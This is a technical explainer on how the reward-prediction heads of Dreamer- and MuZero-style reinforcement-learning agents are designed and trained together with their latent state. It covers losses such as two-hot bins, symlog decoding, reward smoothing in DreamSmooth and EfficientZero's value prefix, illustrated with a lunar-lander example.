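# Reward-prediction heads trained jointly with the latent state in Dreamer- and MuZero-style agents

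## The parts of the agent and the place of the reward head

Dreamer and MuZero are two families of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto published the first of each in 2019. Agents of both kinds learn a model of their surroundings and use it to decide what to do. The agent first compresses its observations, such as raw images, into a vector of numbers called the latent state, and makes all its predictions from that vector. The small network that predicts reward is called the reward head.

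Training uses errors in predicted reward to update both the reward head and the networks beneath it that build the latent state. The agent then uses the head's predictions to choose its behaviour, and most of these predictions are for situations the agent has computed but never observed.

### Reward, return and value

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent takes an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. For example, a lander descending towards a pad might observe a camera image and choose between firing its main engine, firing a side thruster and doing nothing. Its designers might set the reward at +100 for coming to rest on the pad, −100 for a crash, and −0.3 for every step on which the main engine burns. An episode is one attempt, from release to landing or crash, and the agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions.

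What the agent tries to maximise is a sum of rewards over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so dawdling has a price. DreamerV3 (the third Dreamer) and the version of MuZero that plays Atari video games both use 0.997. At that setting the agent looks ahead on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 333, steps.

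A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. Reward and value often differ. A lander that is high up, upright and burning its engine earns −0.3 at that step, yet its value may be close to 100. The reward head predicts the reward at each step, and a separate network predicts the value.

The agent stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. DreamerV3's buffer has a capacity of 5 million, while MuZero on Atari keeps the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 steps each. The buffer holds true rewards, but only for actions the agent took. The agent has to predict the reward for any other action, such as burning the lander's engine a second earlier.

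The agent also needs a memory, because a still image shows where the pad is but not how fast the agent is approaching it. Murphy splits updating an agent's internal state into two steps. The agent first predicts its next state from the current state and action, $z_{t+1|t} = P(z_t, a_t)$, and then corrects the prediction with the new observation, $z_{t+1} = U(z_{t+1|t}, o_{t+1})$. An agent with a learned model can also repeat the prediction step without correcting it, which is how Dreamer's imagination and MuZero's search work.

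### One step through a Dreamer agent

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes DreamerV3, whose latent state has two parts. The recurrent part $h_t$ is deterministic and carries memory. The stochastic part $z_t$ is a random sample and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), captures uncertainty.

When the lander's clock ticks, the agent first updates the recurrent part from the previous latent state and the previous action:

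$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent computes $h_t$ without the current camera image $x_t$. The encoder, the network that turns observations into a latent state, takes $x_t$ and $h_t$ and outputs a probability distribution from which the agent draws $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. A second network, which Hafner and colleagues call the dynamics predictor, predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, giving $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. The recurrent update and this predictor together form the dynamics model, which carries the latent state forward from one step to the next.

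Several heads take the finished pair $(h_t, z_t)$ as input. The reward head predicts $r_t$, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on. The reconstruction head (the decoder) rebuilds the camera image, which forces the latent state to retain information about that image. The actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function) take the same pair as input. The reward head is smaller than either of these two networks. In the earlier *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), it has one layer, while the actor and critic have three each. The latent state therefore has to carry information about reward in a form that a shallow network can read out.

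When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor and does no lookahead. The reward head has no say at that moment. Its influence comes earlier, when the actor learns. For that the agent picks latent states from replayed experience, lets the actor choose actions, and rolls the dynamics model forward without touching the environment. Each such rollout has sixteen latent states. The agent takes a predicted reward at fifteen of them and closes the sum with the critic's value for the last, because a landing may lie far beyond fifteen steps. The exact rule, working backwards from the end, is

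$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\,\big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t\big],$$

with the critic's value standing in for the return at the last latent state. Here $v_t$ is the critic's value and $c_t$ the predicted continuation flag. The flag drops to zero once the imagined lander is down, and so cuts off everything after touchdown. The setting $\lambda = 0.95$ mixes predicted rewards with the critic's estimates along the way. At these settings the first predicted reward enters the return of the starting state with weight 1, the fifteenth with weight 0.47, and the closing value with 0.44, so the reward head still has a good deal of pull at the far end of the rollout.

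The reward head's errors can spread beyond a fifteen-step imagined rollout because the critic learns to match the same returns. If the head often predicts a wrong reward, the error enters the critic and, through it, affects rollouts that never come near the state where the error occurs. DreamerV3 partly counters this by also training the critic on the true rewards in the replay buffer, at a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined ones. The critic is still hard to do without. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, compared the agent with one that only added up predicted rewards to the horizon. The version with a value function solved long-horizon tasks and depended far less on rollout length.

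### Observed and imagined latent states

The agent computes an observed latent state using the real observation at that step, and an imagined latent state using the dynamics model without that observation. The Dreamer literature calls these the posterior and the prior. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains, the encoder in DreamerV3 supplies the posterior and the dynamics predictor supplies the prior.

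Suppose the lander is twelve metres up and sinking by one metre per step. It has just fired its engine, and $h_t$ already includes information about the burn and the frames before it. From $h_t$ alone, the dynamics predictor gives a spread of plausible values for $z_t$, most of them consistent with a craft about eleven metres straight above the pad. But a gust has pushed the craft to the left. The encoder receives the new camera frame, so the $z_t$ it produces reflects the drift. (The vector $z_t$ is a set of learned codes whose meaning lies in what the heads can predict from them, so no single number in it is designed to represent drift.) The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is an observed latent state if $z_t$ is sampled from the encoder, and an imagined one if it is sampled from the dynamics predictor.

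During a rollout, the model receives no new frames. After the first step, the recurrent part of the latent state also depends on imagined samples, so if the model missed a gust, the rollout can't correct the error. By the tenth step, the imagined lander is centred just above the pad. A step or two later, the reward head outputs a value near +100, even though the same burns might have landed the real craft in the gravel.

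The head receives observed and imagined latent states through the same input. Both have the same length and format, and nothing in the vector indicates whether a camera frame was used to compute it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) trains the head of DreamerV2, the second generation, to predict reward from the posterior, so the head learns from observed latent states but is then applied to imagined ones.

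How far the two drift apart depends on the dynamics model, and the models do well at least at predicting images. In the 2019 and 2025 Dreamer papers, the model received five frames of an episode it had not trained on, plus the list of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames without seeing any more images. In the 2025 paper, the decoded images of a maze and a four-legged robot kept the structure of the scene. This test is easier than actor training because the actions came from a recorded episode, whereas an actor in training moves towards states that get high predictions from the reward head and critic. Good images also don't guarantee good reward predictions, since a leg on the pad and a leg beside it may differ by a few pixels.

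### One step through MuZero

MuZero has no decoder. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ is the encoder (unrelated to the $h$ in Dreamer, which denotes the recurrent part). On Atari it takes the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them, and outputs an observed latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward, so the reward head is part of $g$ and receives the action as an input. The prediction function $f$ outputs a policy and a value. Schrittwieser and colleagues require only that the latent state support good predictions of policy, value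 and reward. It need not contain enough information to reconstruct the image, or match the true state of the game.

At every real step, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from $s^0$ one branch at a time. Each pass, called a simulation, has three stages.

1. Starting at the root, the search follows actions that have looked good so far, that the policy favours, or that it has seldom tried, until it comes to an action it has not yet expanded.
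2. There it calls $g$ once for a predicted reward and a new latent state, and $f$ once for a policy and a value.
3. It then carries the result back up the branch. For a branch of length $l$, the estimate at depth $k$ is

$$G^k = r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r_l + \gamma^{l-k} v^l,$$

which is the sum of the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted value at the tip. Each action in the tree keeps the average of all the estimates that have passed through it.

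The search makes 50 such passes per decision on Atari and 800 in board games. The agent then chooses its real action based on how often the search visited each possible action.

Suppose the lander's search compares two branches of two steps each. On the first, the lander burns its engine and then coasts, with predicted rewards of −0.3 and 0 and a value of 80 at the end. The estimated return is $-0.3 + 0.997^2 \times 80$, or about 79.2. On the second, it coasts twice and crashes, with predicted rewards of 0 and −100 and a value of 0 after the crash, so the estimate is −99.7. The search therefore favors the burn. Only the first reward on each branch is predicted from an observed latent state, $s^0$, and a candidate action, while all deeper rewards are predicted from imagined latent states.

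A wrong reward prediction in MuZero's search can affect other branches as well as its own. Since rewards in Atari can be of any size, MuZero rescales its value estimates to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest averages in the tree so far. If one greatly inflated reward raises the largest average, the rescaled differences among all the other branches shrink. The error can also affect training, because the policy learns to imitate the search's visit counts, and the value function learns from ten steps of true reward followed by the search's estimate of the rest.

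Unlike Dreamer, MuZero trains its reward head on imagined latent states. The agent encodes the start of a stretch of replayed experience and applies $g$ five times with the actions that really followed. The resulting latent states are imagined because no later frame went into them, but the buffer holds a true reward for each step, and the head learns from it. In a search, the agent tries actions that nobody took, so the buffer holds no rewards for them.

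MuZero does not use reward prediction on board games. Chess, shogi and Go give no reward until the game ends, so Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward error from training and let the value function predict who will win. MuZero's superhuman play at Go is therefore not evidence for or against reward heads. The Atari results are the relevant ones. There, longer searches brought only slight gains, which levelled off at around 100 simulations, whereas in Go the trained agent kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute the smaller gains in Atari to a less accurate model, but they do not separate errors in reward from errors in the latent state or the value.

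### Lineage, and two questions

Learning from a model's output as if it were experience goes back to Dyna. Sutton's (1990) *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna as a class of architectures in which a single process works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* already calls such models "ofttimes incorrect". One line of work leads from Dyna to MuZero. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) trained an abstract model, without actions, so that its totals matched real returns; its individual rewards need not correspond to any real ones. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) tied each step of the model to real behaviour and trained its reward predictions on real rewards. The other line starts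 with PlaNet, the agent of *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which introduced the two-part latent state and replanned in it at every step. Dreamer replaced the planning with a trained actor, which makes it an instance of Dyna for pixels, according to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026). DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration. Dreamer 4, the agent of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns its world model from video first and gets its reward head afterwards; it obtained diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

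That last result means that the policy improved on the recorded behaviour with no reward except the head's own output. Dreamer 4 is the extreme case, but every agent in both families relies on predicted reward where the environment has supplied none. This raises two questions. The first is what information the latent state keeps and loses because reward errors help to shape it. The lander's latent state may encode the position of the pad to the centimetre but omit a boulder that no recorded descent ever touched. The second is what the reward head's output means for an imagined latent state, when there is no real reward to compare it with.

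## Choosing the head's inputs, target and loss

The designer of a reward head must choose its inputs, the form of its output and the loss used to score its errors. The loss also shapes the latent state through the reward gradient, which is the training signal from reward errors.

### What the head reads

DreamerV3's head reads both $h_t$ and $z_t$. The recurrent part $h_t$ alone would miss anything new in the current camera frame. The stochastic part $z_t$ alone may lack memory: every head receives $h_t$ as well, so nothing in training forces the encoder to copy into $z_t$ what $h_t$ already holds. (Heads that read $z_t$ alone do exist, for instance in a LunarLander experiment on imagined latent states.)

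Some rewards depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, gives a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements, but only the first time in an episode. An image of the player collecting water doesn't show whether the player has collected water before. Minecraft's item rewards also come once per episode, and Hafner and colleagues made these easier to predict by adding to the observation the largest number of each item held so far.

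DreamerV3's head takes the latent state after the rewarded event and predicts the reward that arrived with frame $x_t$. It doesn't need the action as a separate input because $h_t$ already contains the last action. MuZero's head uses the candidate action and the latent state before the event. On Atari, the agent encodes the action as 6×6 planes and stacks them onto the latent state, which has the same resolution.

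The two arrangements give different outputs when chance decides the reward. Suppose the lander is a metre above the edge of the pad, and a gust will determine whether it lands (+100, with probability 0.7) or crashes (−100, with probability 0.3). A head that reads the latent state before the gust can do no better than predict the average, 40, which is a reward the environment never gives. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so its search has to use such averages. DreamerV3 samples an outcome, so about 70% of its rollouts should contain a landed craft and a predicted reward near +100, and the rest a wreck and a predicted reward near −100.

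Over many rollouts the average is again 40, but only if the dynamics model assigns the correct probabilities. If it gives the landing a probability of 0.95, the average rises to 90, even though the head predicts the correct reward for every imagined latent state. In MuZero the same error would appear in the reward prediction itself.

Agents also differ in how they index rewards. In DreamerV3, $r_t$ is the reward for action $a_{t-1}$, whereas in other agents it is the reward for $a_t$. If a programmer moves recorded data between these conventions without shifting the rewards, the head is trained to predict the reward for an action that its input doesn't contain. If the lander burns its engine on 40% of such steps, a head trained with squared error will predict about −0.12 for all of them, instead of −0.3 when the engine burns and 0 when it doesn't.

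### From squared error to bins

The first two Dreamers treated the reward as a draw from a normal distribution with fixed variance. Fitting such a distribution comes down to minimising the squared error,

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12(\hat r - r)^2,$$

whose gradient with respect to the prediction is $\hat r - r$. The signal therefore grows with the size of the reward. Starting from a prediction of zero, one landing at +100 pulls on the head, and on the encoder beneath it, 333 times as hard as one engine burn at −0.3.

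That is awkward for an agent meant to run on many tasks with one set of settings. Hafner and colleagues warn that squared error can diverge on large targets. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. Absolute error and the Huber loss (squared for small errors, absolute for large ones) slow learning, and dividing rewards by a running estimate of their scale changes the target during training.

MuZero solves the problem on Atari in two steps. It first compresses the reward with

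$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big)+\epsilon x, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001,$$

which behaves roughly like a square root for rewards of moderate size. (Schrittwieser and colleagues print $\epsilon x$ inside the bracket, where it would treat gains and losses slightly differently.) It then turns regression into classification. The head has 601 outputs, one for each whole number from −300 to 300, and a softmax converts these outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. A compressed reward of 3.7 becomes a label with weight 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. A reward of 1 compresses to 0.415, so its label has weight 0.585 on bin 0 and 0.415 on bin 1.

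Training minimises the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probabilities, which is lowest when the two match. To recover a reward, the agent averages the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and applies $h^{-1}$ to the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues found cross-entropy more stable than squared error for Atari's rewards and values, which vary widely in scale.

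DreamerV3 compresses harder, with a function called symlog and its inverse, symexp:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \operatorname{symexp}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\big(e^{|x|}-1\big).$$

Symlog leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and maps 1 million to 13.8. The head's bins are evenly spaced from −20 to 20 and then passed through symexp, which places them close together around zero and far apart at the extremes. The revised papers don't give the number of bins, but the January 2023 version by Hafner and colleagues has 255. That is also the default in PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot*, which implements the encoding.

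The label is called two-hot because exactly two entries can differ from zero. For a reward $r$ between neighbouring bins $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$ they are

$$w_k=\frac{b_{k+1}-r}{b_{k+1}-b_k}, \qquad w_{k+1}=\frac{r-b_k}{b_{k+1}-b_k}.$$

A reward of 1 works out as follows.

1. With 255 bins, the spacing before symexp is $40/254 = 0.1575$, and the middle bin is exactly 0.
2. The fourth bin above the middle lies at $\operatorname{symexp}(0.630)=0.877$ and the fifth at $\operatorname{symexp}(0.787)=1.198$. The reward falls between them.
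3. The lower bin gets weight $(1.198-1)/(1.198-0.877)=0.62$ and the upper one 0.38.
4. Averaging the two bins by these weights gives back $0.62\times0.877+0.38\times1.198=1.00$.

The loss is $-\sum_i w_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the head gives to bin $i$. Its gradient with respect to the head's raw outputs is $p_i - w_i$, which always lies between −1 and 1. A landing at +100 now pulls on the latent state about as hard as an engine burn. (One sentence in both the revised 2023 paper and the 2025 paper still assigns the reward predictor a squared error on symlog values. The detailed descriptions in both have the two-hot loss.)

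The January 2023 version of DreamerV3 instead averaged the bins on the symlog scale and then applied symexp to the result. It also computed the label on that scale, so a reward of 1 got weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The later change matters only when the head can't predict the reward with certainty, but then the effect is large, because the average of the symlog rewards isn't the symlog of the average reward. If the latent state doesn't reveal whether the lander came down on the pad or beside it, a perfectly trained head gives the following outputs.

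| Design | Bins | Smallest and largest positive bin, as rewards | Output for a 70% chance of +100 and a 30% chance of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero on Atari | 601 | 3 and about 58,700 | about 21 |
| DreamerV3, January 2023 | 255 | 0.17 and about 485 million | about 5 |
| DreamerV3, revised | 255 | 0.17 and about 485 million | 40 |

Only the revised DreamerV3 head predicts the true average reward. The other two shrink their predictions towards zero when a large reward is uncertain, so the agent undervalues a chance of a large reward and underestimates the risk from a small chance of a large penalty. A predicted reward of 5 from one of these two heads can mean either a certain reward of 5 or a good chance of 100.

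There is reasonable evidence that bins improve the whole agent, but it doesn't isolate the reward head's contribution. Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. The two-hot loss ranked third in importance, behind the loss that keeps latent states predictable and the rescaling of returns, though each technique was critical on some tasks and irrelevant on others. But they removed the two-hot loss from the reward head and the critic together, so the benefit may come mostly from the critic. In the January 2023 version, they attribute faster learning under sparse rewards to the critic's bins, probably because such rewards and returns cluster around two separate values, and a single number can't represent both clusters as a set of bins can.

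More recent work keeps the bins and changes the label. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, describe an agent that converts observations into short sequences of discrete tokens and predicts the next ones. Its reward head is a network with a single hidden layer that reads the history up to and including the latest action, so like MuZero's it predicts the reward before the outcome is known. The label comes from a method called HL-Gauss. Instead of splitting the weight between two bins, HL-Gauss centres a bell curve on $\operatorname{symlog}(r)$ and gives each bin the area of the curve that falls inside it:

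$$w_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i-\operatorname{symlog}(r)}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{i-1}-\operatorname{symlog}(r)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $b_{i-1}$ and $b_i$ are the edges of the bin, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. With a two-hot label, the loss is the same for a guess three bins away as for one a hundred bins away. With a bell curve, the loss is lower for near misses. Cohen and colleagues adopted the bell curve because earlier research had found it clearly better than two-hot labels, though that finding was for value functions, not rewards. Their critic has 128 bins, and they describe the reward predictor as similar.

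Simulus also averages on the symlog scale before applying symexp, so it should predict large rewards too low when it is uncertain, much as the January 2023 DreamerV3 did. In an early version of the paper, removing classification lowered the agent's scores, but less than removing its exploration bonus did. That test again changed reward and value prediction together, and it used eight Atari games on which the full agent had already done especially well.

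### Starting at zero

Bins that reach 485 million cause a problem at the start of training. An untrained head gives each bin a probability of about 1/255, so its predicted reward is near zero only if the huge positive and negative bins cancel. If random initial weights make the raw output for the top bin just 0.01 higher than that for the bottom bin, this pair alone adds about 19,000 to the predicted reward. The actor's early updates would then optimize for predicted rewards that come from the random weights.

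Hafner and colleagues noticed that large initial predictions from the reward head and the critic delayed learning, so they initialized the output weights of both to zero. All raw outputs are then equal, so the positive and negative bins cancel and the predicted reward is 0 for every latent state. Because the bins reach such large magnitudes, they recommend summing the positive and negative bins separately, each from small to large, so that rounding errors don't spoil the cancellation.

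If the reward head's output weights start at zero, the reward loss doesn't shape the encoder until the second update. Its gradient reaches the latent state through those weights, so on the first update it changes only the output layer.

The initial setting does not prevent large errors in predicted reward later in training. Cross-entropy does not depend on the distance between bins, so if a trained head wrongly places a probability of 0.001 on a bin near 1 million, the predicted reward rises by about 1,000 but the loss by only about 0.001. Training pushes such stray probabilities down on replayed data, but not directly on latent states unlike any in the buffer.

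### Rewards that the head misses

A head that starts out predicting zero may also keep doing so. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 at a single step and 0 at every other step. If the head predicts this reward one step late, it is wrong at both the true step and the next, for a total squared error of 2. If it predicts zero throughout, the total is 1. Predicting zero is therefore safer unless the head can predict exactly when the reward occurs.

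Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) proposed this in *DreamSmooth* as the reason DreamerV3 misses many sparse rewards. They plotted true and predicted rewards over whole episodes. In Crafter, the head predicted no reward for most achievements. In a version of RoboDesk where a simulated arm has to complete three tasks in order for 300 points each, the head didn't reliably predict the reward for the second task, and the policy got stuck after the first. In a simulated earthmoving task, the head missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the policy often dropped them beside it. The camera images help explain the errors, since the frame in which a block first touches a bin looks almost the same as the frames around it.

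The argument from squared error is incomplete because, when the head can't distinguish several frames, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average reward, not zero. If one frame in nine has a reward of 300 and the rest have none, predicting 33 for each instead of zero lowers the total squared error from 90,000 to about 80,000. This reduction is small, so the pressure to learn the reward is weak.

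DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over bins instead of using squared error, so it can represent a one-in-nine chance of a reward of 300. Averaging the bins as rewards gives the mean, about 33. Averaging them on the symlog scale gives $e^{\ln(301)/9}-1$, or about 0.9, which is barely visible on a plot next to a reward of 300. The published DreamerV3 averaged on the symlog scale when Lee and colleagues ran their experiments, so the head may have represented some of the "missed" rewards and the decoding step may then have lost them. They didn't test this. They tried squared and absolute error on RoboDesk, again with symlog targets, and both still gave poor reward predictions. Absolute error also made the agent significantly worse, which is consistent with its favouring the median, since the median of eight zeros and one 300 is 0.

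Their remedy, DreamSmooth, changes the target. When an episode ends, the agent replaces each reward by a weighted average of its neighbours,

$$\tilde r_t=\sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_i f_i=1,$$

and stores only the smoothed rewards in the replay buffer. Lee and colleagues tried three sets of weights. Uniform smoothing spreads a reward evenly over nine steps, so 300 becomes nine rewards of 33. Gaussian smoothing, with a standard deviation of three steps, gives about 40 at the true step and 24 three steps to either side. An exponential moving average (EMA) spreads the reward only over later steps. A prediction that is off by a step or two now costs little, and the code needs just one extra line.

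Smoothing rewards can change which policy is optimal. Lee and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same when the smoothing weights use only past rewards. With Gaussian or uniform weights, the smoothed reward at one step depends on what the policy does next, so the head's target shifts as the policy changes.

Smoothing can also change the total of a reward given at the end of an episode. The paper's formula repeats the final reward beyond the last step, so a lander's +100 for touchdown adds up to 167 under uniform smoothing. An EMA reduces the total instead, because the delayed part falls after the episode ends. For tasks that give a reward on the last step, a designer would have to correct the smoothing weights near the end of the episode.

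Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3 on RoboDesk, earthmoving and a task in which a robot hand rotates a block. Smoothing also helped two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the hand task. It made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where reward is easier to predict. Most of these comparisons used three runs each.

Crafter is the exception, because the agents with Gaussian and uniform smoothing scored worse there than plain DreamerV3. Yet Lee and colleagues found that, for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached, smoothing made the head predict more than half of the target reward more often at the exact step of the achievement.

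One reason is that the count ignores false alarms. To test whether these were the cause, Lee and colleagues compared uniform weights over past rewards only, future rewards only, or both. The agent did best with past rewards only and worst with future rewards only, and heads trained to anticipate rewards were more likely to predict rewards that never came. Such a head learns to predict part of the reward when the agent is standing next to a diamond, because mining usually followed in the recorded episodes. In imagination, the actor can then collect that part without mining the diamond.

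Two further tests on RoboDesk help explain why the head misses rewards. Enlarging it from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 had a negligible effect, so capacity wasn't the limit. Drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward helped, though less than smoothing, and it requires specifying in advance which rewards are sparse. The rarity of these rewards therefore explains part of the problem, and uncertainty about their timing probably explains much of the rest.

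EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, deals with timing without altering the recorded rewards. Its head predicts a running total, called the value prefix:

$$P_k=r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k.$$

A recurrent network takes the imagined latent states in order and outputs the total reward so far, $P_l$ after $l$ steps. This suits a tree search, which scores a branch of length $l$ by $P_l+\gamma^l v^l$ and does not require the exact step at which each reward occurred.

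The new target also removes the advantage of always predicting zero. Suppose the lander touches down on the third of five steps and the head places the reward on the fourth. Only $P_3$ is wrong, whereas a head that always predicts zero gets $P_3$, $P_4$ and $P_5$ wrong. If the reward falls on the last step of the window, predicting it late and predicting zero give the same error.

Dreamer can't adopt the value prefix as easily because its return mixes in the critic's estimate at every step, which requires each reward separately. Subtracting each prefix from the next would recover the separate rewards, but it would also bring back the timing errors.

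## Training the head and the latent state together

Dreamer- and MuZero-style agents both train by backpropagation. The agent works backwards from an error through every calculation behind the prediction to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights at once. Dreamer and MuZero differ in the route a reward error takes and in the kind of latent state the head trains on.

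### The reward gradient in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 trains its model on 16 replayed sequences at a time, each 64 steps long. For one sequence, Hafner and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)+1.0\,\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}\Big],$$

averaged over the random draws of $z_t$. The first three terms are the reconstruction loss, the reward loss (the two-hot cross-entropy) and the loss for the continuation flag. The last two compare the encoder's distribution over $z_t$ with the dynamics predictor's.

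Suppose the lander touches down at step 40 of a sequence and the head predicts a reward near 0 instead of +100. The reward gradient then takes this route:

1. It starts at the head's raw outputs, passes through the head's one hidden layer, and arrives at $h_{40}$ and $z_{40}$.
2. From $z_{40}$ it enters the encoder and changes how the encoder processes frame 40.
3. From $h_{40}$ it goes through the recurrent update to $h_{39}$ and $z_{39}$, and from $z_{39}$ into the encoder's processing of frame 39.
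4. The third step repeats until the gradient reaches the start of the sequence. It ends there, because the agent begins each sequence from a latent state stored in the replay buffer and treats that as a constant.

A reward at step 40 can therefore train the encoder to record something visible only at step 5, such as a damaged leg, but not anything that happened before the sequence began.

The second step needs a trick. Each $z_t$ consists of several categorical variables, and in the 200-million-parameter model each variable takes one of 64 codes. A draw jumps from one code to another, so it has no useful derivative. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* gets round this with the straight-through estimator:

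$$z=\text{onehot}(\text{draw})+\pi-\operatorname{sg}(\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the encoder's vector of probabilities, and $\operatorname{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward but blocks its gradient. In the forward pass, the two copies of $\pi$ cancel, so the head receives the sampled code. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a gradient, so the head's error gradient reaches the probabilities as if they had been the head's input.

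For example, suppose one variable has two codes, which happen to mean "leg on the pad" (probability 0.6) and "leg beside the pad" (0.4), and the agent draws the second. If the gradient of the reward loss is −1 for the first code and +1 for the second, the gradient at the encoder's raw outputs is −0.48 and +0.48. The update makes "leg on the pad" more likely, even though the agent didn't draw it. The estimate is biased because it assumes that the loss changes linearly between the codes, although the head never receives anything in between.

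The first Dreamer did not have this problem because its $z_t$ was Gaussian. It computed each sample as $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, so it could differentiate through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ exactly.

The reward gradient never reaches the dynamics predictor, because the head takes $z_t$ from the encoder during training. In imagined rollouts, the dynamics predictor supplies $z_t$ at every step.

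### How the KL terms connect observed and imagined states

The predictor learns from the two remaining terms of the loss. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when two distributions agree and large when $p$ gives little probability to something likely under $q$. With $q$ for the encoder's distribution and $p$ for the predictor's, the terms are

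$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\operatorname{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\operatorname{sg}(p)]\big).$$

Before weighting, the dynamics loss $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ and the representation loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ always have the same value, but their gradients differ. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's. Its gradient also runs through $h_t$ into the recurrent update and earlier latent states. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, moves the encoder towards codes the predictor can predict.

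Reward can influence imagined latent states indirectly. The reward gradient trains the encoder to record in $z_{40}$ that a leg is on the pad. The dynamics loss then trains the predictor to give that code a suitable probability before the frame arrives. In a later rollout, the predictor may sample that code, and the reward head may output a reward near +100.

The representation loss has the opposite effect, because any unpredictable detail in $z_t$ raises the KL. In the earlier example of a gust near the edge of the pad, the lander had a 0.7 chance of landing. If the latent state doesn't record the outcome, the head's average loss is at least 0.61 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Recording the outcome removes that loss. It also adds 0.61 nats to the average KL, but at a weight of 0.1 this adds only 0.06 to the encoder's loss. DreamerV3's loss weights therefore strongly favour keeping an unpredictable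 fact if it determines the reward. Recording a boulder that never affected any reward doesn't reduce the head's loss, so whether it stays in the latent state depends on the reconstruction loss.

The maximum in both formulas implements a technique called free bits. While the KL is below 1 nat, both losses are constant, so their gradients are zero. Hafner and colleagues use this to avoid a degenerate solution in which $z_t$ is easy to predict because it contains almost no information.

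Free bits can also distort the probabilities of rewarded outcomes. Suppose a single variable in $z_t$ records whether the lander landed or crashed, and nothing else in the frame is hard to predict. If the predictor gives a landing a probability of 0.95, a real crash has a KL of $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0 nats, so training lowers the probability. Real landings have a KL below 1 nat, so they contribute no gradient to raise it. The probability falls past the true value of 0.7 and stops at 0.63, where a crash has a KL of 1 nat. Imagined rewards then average 26 instead of 40, even though the head predicts the correct reward for each outcome. In a busier scene, other surprises raise the KL above 1 nat and landings contribute gradient again, so this bias should be largest in simple, predictable environments.

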